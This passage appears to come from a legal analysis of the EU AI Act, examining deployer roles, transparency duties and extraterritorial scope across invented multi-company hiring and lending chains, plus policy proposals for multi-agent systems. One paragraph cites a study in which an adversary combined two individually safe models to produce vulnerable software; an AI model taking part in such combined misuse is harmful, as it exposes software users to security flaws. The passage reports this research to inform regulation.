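A call does not change the original provider's documents, but Article 25(1)(c) must cover some changes in actual use, or it would have little effect on deployers. However, use outside the intended purpose can also be "reasonably foreseeable misuse" under the Act. A single improvised call seems closer to misuse, while an arrangement under which the assistant ranks the applicants for every vacancy seems closer to a new purpose. Article 25 doesn't specify how to distinguish the two.

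It is also unclear whether a choice that makes the employer a deployer should be enough to make it a provider. An employer that could expect its agent to rank applicants with a general-purpose assistant is probably the assistant's deployer. Making it a provider on the same basis would be much harsher, because providers have heavier duties, many of which apply before the system is first used. On the more cautious view, an unexpected call does not make the employer a provider, but the employer becomes one if staff learn of the practice and let it continue. The European Commission plans to explain the circumstances covered by Article 25(1) in its value-chain guidelines, which may settle the question.

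### Transparency duties under Article 50

Article 50 applies to certain kinds of system and content, whether or not the system is high-risk. It requires deployers to disclose deep fakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest, and to inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives a maximum fine for breaches of Article 50 that is the same as the maximum for breaches of Article 26.

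Article 50(1) does not apply to backend calls between AI systems, so it does not apply to the ranking agent's scores if they go only to the hiring agent. It would probably not apply even if a recruiter could see the scores, because the European Commission also excludes backend decision-support systems whose users see the output but cannot interact with the system directly.

The exclusion for backend calls covers only the provider's duty under Article 50(1). Suppose a company's customer service agent sends recordings of callers' voices to another company's system, which infers their mood so that the agent can route the calls. The callers never see the result, but the deployer of the mood system must still tell them about the system under Article 50(3). If the company using the agent is the deployer, it must arrange this notice before the agent sends the first recording.

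A deployer may have a similar duty to label an image that its agent orders for an advertisement, if the image is a deep fake. Jones Walker points out that the deployer cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable marking for this, because people cannot perceive it. Text on matters of public interest needs no disclosure if it has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody has editorial responsibility for it. A company whose agent orders such a text from another system cannot use this exception if the text is published without that review or control.

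The exclusion for backend calls does not affect the rejected applicants' right to information under Article 26(11) either. The European Commission describes the duty to inform them as complementary to Article 50 and allows companies to give both kinds of information in one notice. If the employer's hiring agent also chats with applicants, it could tell them in its opening message that they are talking to an AI system and another one will rank their applications.

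## Who is the deployer when several companies are involved

When several companies share the work, each may believe that another has the duty to tell applicants about an AI system, even if a person selected every system in advance. The five invented chains below differ only in the companies involved and how they divide the work. In each chain, somebody chose the called system before the first call, and nobody watched the calls.

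### Five chains

In the simplest chain, the employer's staff connect its hiring agent to a vendor's ranking system. They set the weight of each qualification and the cut-off score, and the employer holds the account.

The employer may instead have its agent order a shortlist of 12 from a recruitment firm. The firm's consultants chose the ranking software. They turn the job description into criteria, run the 400 applications through the software and check the names before delivering them. The employer does not know which software they use.

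A software platform may also supply the hiring agent and run it on its own servers. The platform's engineers choose a ranking system that another vendor sells separately, hold the account with that vendor, and may replace the system without notice. The employer enters the vacancy and its requirements, which the agent converts into criteria, but the employer cannot see or change the agent's tools.

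A parent company and its three subsidiaries might centralise their recruitment. The parent chooses the ranking system, holds the licence, sets the cut-off score and runs the hiring agent. The subsidiaries must use the agent for every vacancy, but each writes its own criteria and decides whom to hire.

Finally, a woman asks the assistant on her phone to apply to her bank for a loan to pay for a new kitchen. The assistant sends her income and debts to the bank's system, which assesses her creditworthiness. The bank bought the system and decides how much each debt counts.

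The table lists the deployer of the called system, which is the bank's system in the loan case and the ranking system in the others. The benefit column leaves out suppliers' fees because every supplier earns one. The contractual column lists whoever holds the licence or the account, because a clause naming the deployer could name any company in any of the cases.

| Chain | Control reading | Benefit reading | Contractual reading | Likeliest answer under the Commission's definition |
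|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer configures a vendor's system | Employer | Employer | Employer | Employer |
| Employer orders a shortlist from a recruitment firm | Firm | Employer and firm | Firm | Firm |
| Platform supplies the agent and selects the ranking system | Mainly the platform | Employer | Platform | Platform, though the employer deploys the hiring agent |
| Parent runs the agent for its subsidiaries | Parent and the recruiting subsidiary | Mainly the subsidiary | Parent | Parent and the recruiting subsidiary |
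| Private person's assistant calls a bank's system | Bank | Bank, and the borrower but for the exception for private use | Bank | Bank |

#### The recruitment firm

Under the benefit reading, the employer is also a deployer of the firm's software, because the employer gets a shortlist without doing the work. The Commission's example of the advertising client counts against this, because the employer, like that client, lets the firm decide whether and how to use AI. The firm is therefore probably the only deployer.

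The applicants applied to the employer, but the firm has to tell them that a high-risk system is ranking them. *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Yusifli, 2024), a report on employers and workers under the Act, points out that Article 86 lets an affected person ask the deployer to explain a decision. The firm can explain why a rejected applicant came 40th, but the employer decided to consider only 12 people. The employer is still the deployer of its own agent, but an agent that only places orders may not be high-risk, in which case Article 26 gives the applicants no rights against the employer.

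#### The platform

The platform chain is the hardest of the five, partly because it may contain one AI system or two. The law firm Bristows writes that this depends on whether an orchestrating agent's sub-agents are on the market independently or work only as internal components. If the ranking system were a component of the platform's product, the platform would be the provider of the whole product, including the ranking system, and the employer would be its deployer.

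Here the ranking system is a separate product. The platform decided to use it and could stop using it at any time, while the employer decided only that some software should rank its applicants. The European Commission ties authority to decisions about a system's purpose and about how to use it. The employer made a decision about purpose but has little say in how the system is used.

The platform could object that it has no vacancies to fill and only provides tools to companies that do. A court might accept this, especially if the agent passes the employer's requirements to the ranking system unchanged. The answer in the table is therefore only moderately certain. The employer would probably be a deployer too if it could switch the ranking system off.

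The answer makes only a limited difference to the applicants, because the employer deploys the hiring agent in any case. That agent is probably high-risk because it draws up the shortlist, so the employer must inform the applicants and assign somebody to oversee it. But that person would see only the finished shortlist. As Bristows notes, when agents hand tasks to one another, no human sees the intermediate steps that the Act assumes someone will review.

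#### The group of companies

Only the parent has a licence, so it is the only deployer under the contractual reading. Under the benefit reading, the subsidiary is the more likely deployer, because the system helps fill the subsidiary's vacancy. Both are deployers under the control reading, because the parent chose the ranking system for the group and set the cut-off, while the subsidiary decides what to look for and whom to hire.

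The European Commission wrote its rule on employees for individuals who act under a company's instructions and control. A subsidiary might argue that it resembles an employee because it has to use the agent on the parent's orders, but it is a legal person that recruits its own staff by its own criteria. If the parent also wrote the criteria and told the subsidiary whom to hire, the parent would probably be the only deployer.

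#### The private borrower

The borrower gains from the loan, so the benefit reading would count her as a deployer if she were not acting privately. Fischer (2025), in *Who is a deployer within the meaning of the European AI Regulation?*, a commentary for a Swiss centre for banking law, gives a reason to exclude her even without that exception. Fischer takes "under its authority" to distinguish using a system from merely enjoying it and its results. A customer can put questions to a bank's chatbot, but the bank controls how the chatbot responds and is therefore the likely deployer. The bank is still the likely deployer if the customer's assistant asks the questions for her.

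The exception matters more when a private person does direct the called system. Suppose the woman's assistant has a company's image generator make a deep fake of her brother for a birthday card. She decides what the generator is used for and how, but she is not a deployer, and the company is only the generator's provider, so this use has no deployer. The European Commission accepts that result and extends it to deep fakes that private individuals post on social media. The provider must still mark the image in a machine-readable form, but nobody has to add a visible label.

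An activity can be professional even if someone uses a private assistant for it. The Commission regards an activity as professional if someone regularly gains an economic benefit from it or is otherwise doing business or freelance work. A recruiter who ranks applicants with the assistant on her own phone is acting for her employer, which is the deployer.

### Two deployers of one system

The answer for the group of companies assumes that one AI system can have two deployers. It clearly can when they use the system separately, as a vendor's hundred customers do. Article 3(16) defines the recall of an AI system "made available to deployers", in the plural (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). But the plural may refer only to separate users like those customers, so it is weak evidence that two companies responsible for the same 400 calls can both be deployers.

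Other wording gives more support to the view that a system can have several deployers. Article 3(4) requires a deployer to use a system under its authority, but does not require that authority to be exclusive. The European Commission writes that employees are not "separate deployers for that system", which it would have little need to say if a system could have only one deployer. The Commission also accepts that one company can be both provider and deployer of a system, so roles under the Act can overlap. According to Fabiano, the Act recognises that AI systems often involve many contributors, from the developers of the underlying models to the organisations that deploy them.

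The best argument against counting several companies as deployers for the same use is that the AI Act lacks the GDPR's clause on joint controllers. The legislature had the GDPR in mind when it wrote the Act, since Article 26(9) refers to the GDPR's impact assessments. It may have left the clause out because it wanted only one company to be responsible for each use.

The more natural reading of Article 3(4) applies the definition to each company separately, so a parent and its subsidiary may both be deployers. If the Act aimed to allow only one, it would need a rule for choosing between two companies that both meet the definition, and it has none. An authority would have no legal basis for deciding which company to release from a deployer's obligations.

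The clause's absence does affect how the parent and the subsidiary share the work. Unlike the joint controllers in the *Fashion ID* case, they could not divide responsibility by stage. Apart from the limits on the duties for input data and logs, each would have all of a deployer's duties in full, and the authorities could hold either responsible for a breach.

### Duties performed twice, or by nobody

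The official text of the Act's *Article 26*, on the European Commission's help site, has no rule on how two deployers should organise human oversight together.

Some duplication is harmless. If the parent and the subsidiary each tell the 400 applicants about the ranking system, each applicant gets two emails. Article 26(11) does not prevent the companies from sending a single notice that names both. If both report the same serious incident, the vendor and the authority have to work out that the two reports describe one incident.

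Duplicate oversight can do more damage. Suppose the ranking system undervalues foreign degrees. The parent's overseer notices and changes a setting to add five points to the affected scores. A recruiter at the subsidiary notices the same problem and, unaware of the change, adds another five by hand. Applicants with foreign degrees now rank above equally good applicants without them.

The parent and the subsidiary may also disagree about whether to stop using the ranking system. The Act requires the subsidiary to suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, and the parent's order to use the hiring agent for every vacancy cannot override that duty. To avoid the conflict, the parent should let each subsidiary switch off the ranking without asking first.

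Gaps between the companies' checks are harder to notice than duplicate checks. The subsidiary may check that applicants have uploaded complete CVs, and the parent may check that the ranking system handles complete CVs correctly. If the hiring agent drops every page after the third, both checks pass but the ranking is still wrong. Each company has checked the input data at the point it thought it controlled, but neither has tested what the agent passes to the ranking system.

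In the platform chain, there can similarly be no company with a duty to keep the logs. Suppose the vendor's system stores its logs in the platform's customer account and keeps no copy. Neither the vendor nor the employer controls the logs, so neither has a duty to keep them. The platform does control them, but if a court decided that it was a supplier and not a deployer, Article 26(6) would not apply to it either. The platform could then delete the logs after a week without breaching that provision.

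The duty to inform workers applies only to a deployer that is also an employer. Suppose 30 of the 400 applicants already work for the subsidiary and want a promotion. If the contractual reading were right and only the parent were the deployer, neither company would be both the deployer and these workers' employer, and it is doubtful whether anyone would have to inform them. Yusifli observes that the Act does not link the companies in the AI supply chain to the parties in an employment relationship. Treating the subsidiary as a deployer closes this gap, which is a good reason to prefer that answer.

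The companies can reduce these risks by agreeing in writing who sends the notices, who watches the scores and who keeps the logs. Each should also check that the other has done its part, because an agreement does not release either company from its own duties.

### A parent company outside the Union

Suppose the parent is in Toronto and directs the hiring agent from there, while one of its subsidiaries, in Lyon, receives the shortlists. The subsidiary is a deployer in the Union, so Article 2(1)(b) covers it. The relevant rule for the parent is Article 2(1)(c), which applies to providers and deployers outside the Union "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). Yusifli gives the similar example of an international employer that uses a high-risk system to evaluate workers in the Union.

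A court would probably reject the argument, which the parent might make, that the ranking system's output is a set of scores used by its agent in Toronto, and that only 12 names reach Lyon. The argument has some logic for the ranking system, but accepting it would let any company abroad escape the Act by putting one more program between an AI system and its European office. Recital 22 gives preventing circumvention as a reason for the rule. The argument also doesn't help with the hiring agent, whose own output is the shortlist.

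*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) notes that the recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while the article only requires that the output is used there. The European Commission takes a position between the two in paragraph 13 of its July 2026 guidelines. It says the duties on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deep fakes and certain texts cover foreign deployers that themselves foresee that the output will be used in the Union, for example because they direct or authorise its distribution there.

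The Toronto parent is covered under all these versions because it sends the shortlists to Lyon itself. The versions could give different answers if the parent had ranked candidates for a job in Toronto and a manager in Lyon later found the list on a shared drive and hired from it. The output would then be used in the Union, which satisfies the article, even though the parent never intended that. Under the Commission's approach, the parent would be exempt only if it could neither foresee nor control how the list reached Lyon. That would be hard to show if it had opened the drive to the whole group.

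A court would start from the article, since a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Paragraph 13 also concerns only the transparency duties, so a company should not rely on it for recruitment. Article 2(1)(c) applies only to companies that are already providers or deployers. If the Toronto parent only rented servers to its subsidiaries, the use of the shortlists in Lyon would not give the parent authority over the ranking system.

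### Proposals for agents that cross company boundaries

Even if every company knows its role, none of them may see the whole chain. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief by Nugteren for the Quebec AI research institute Mila, addresses this problem, mainly for agents that interact across company boundaries. The Act requires providers to analyse how their systems interact with others, but each provider sees only its own part, and no mechanism exists for sharing what it finds.

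Some of the evidence concerns harm that arises only when systems work together. Nugteren cites a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two AI models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined and under 3% when used separately. The experiment shows that testing each system alone can miss a danger. However, it examined how an adversary could combine safe models, so it is weaker evidence about accidents between ordinary business agents.

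In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI could work out which agent had caused a group of agents to fail, and at which step. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to annotate the logs and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. The researchers had the full logs. An employer with only its own agent's records would find it even harder to tell whether the hiring agent, the ranking system or the connection between them had caused a good applicant to be rejected.

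None of Nugteren's nine recommendations would change the definition of a deployer, but several would make it easier to establish who decided what, and to perform a deployer's duties afterwards. Nugteren sees a "specification gap" in the Act because it gives deployers no framework for stating, before they buy a system, how it should behave alongside other agents. Nugteren therefore recommends that the AI Office and ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, write procurement guidance and templates. An employer could use a template to require its platform to identify every agent it calls and keep logs of each exchange.

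Such requirements only work if suppliers can meet them. Nugteren wants the European standards bodies to support secure ways for agents to communicate, with verifiable identifiers and common rules for logging. In the platform chain, the employer could then find out which ranking system had processed its applications, even if the platform had switched systems twice that month. Providers would also have to document how their agents behave when they cooperate or compete with others, or disclose that they have not tested this. For high-risk systems, testing would be mandatory wherever use with other agents is foreseeable. No provider can test its agent with every possible partner, so the brief suggests testing typical situations, such as conflicting instructions, and running pilot projects before any standard is fixed.

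Responding to the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, Nugteren also recommends extending the transparency duties in Article 50 so that people learn when several agents have contributed to an output. The final version of July only partly achieves this, because the disclosure it calls for when an agent relies on another system's output helps the recruiter but not the applicants.

After an incident, each company currently reports what it can see in its own logs. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, so no authority receives a full account. Nugteren proposes joint investigations, with criteria for when companies must cooperate and what they must share. Users, researchers and civil society groups could also report suspected incidents. This would help in the hiring chains, where an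 organisation that collects complaints from many rejected applicants may spot a pattern that no single employer could see. The AI Office would need its own specialists in multi-agent systems for this work.

The most far-reaching proposal would change which agents are high-risk. Nugteren asks the Commission to consider adding agents to Annex III once they pass certain thresholds of autonomy or capability, taking into account the tools they can use. An agent that only queries a search engine would be in a different category from one with access to financial systems. The employer's agent that orders shortlists from a recruitment firm might then become high-risk even though it does not rank candidates itself. If so, the employer would have a deployer's duties for that agent, including human oversight, but the firm would still be the deployer of its own ranking software.
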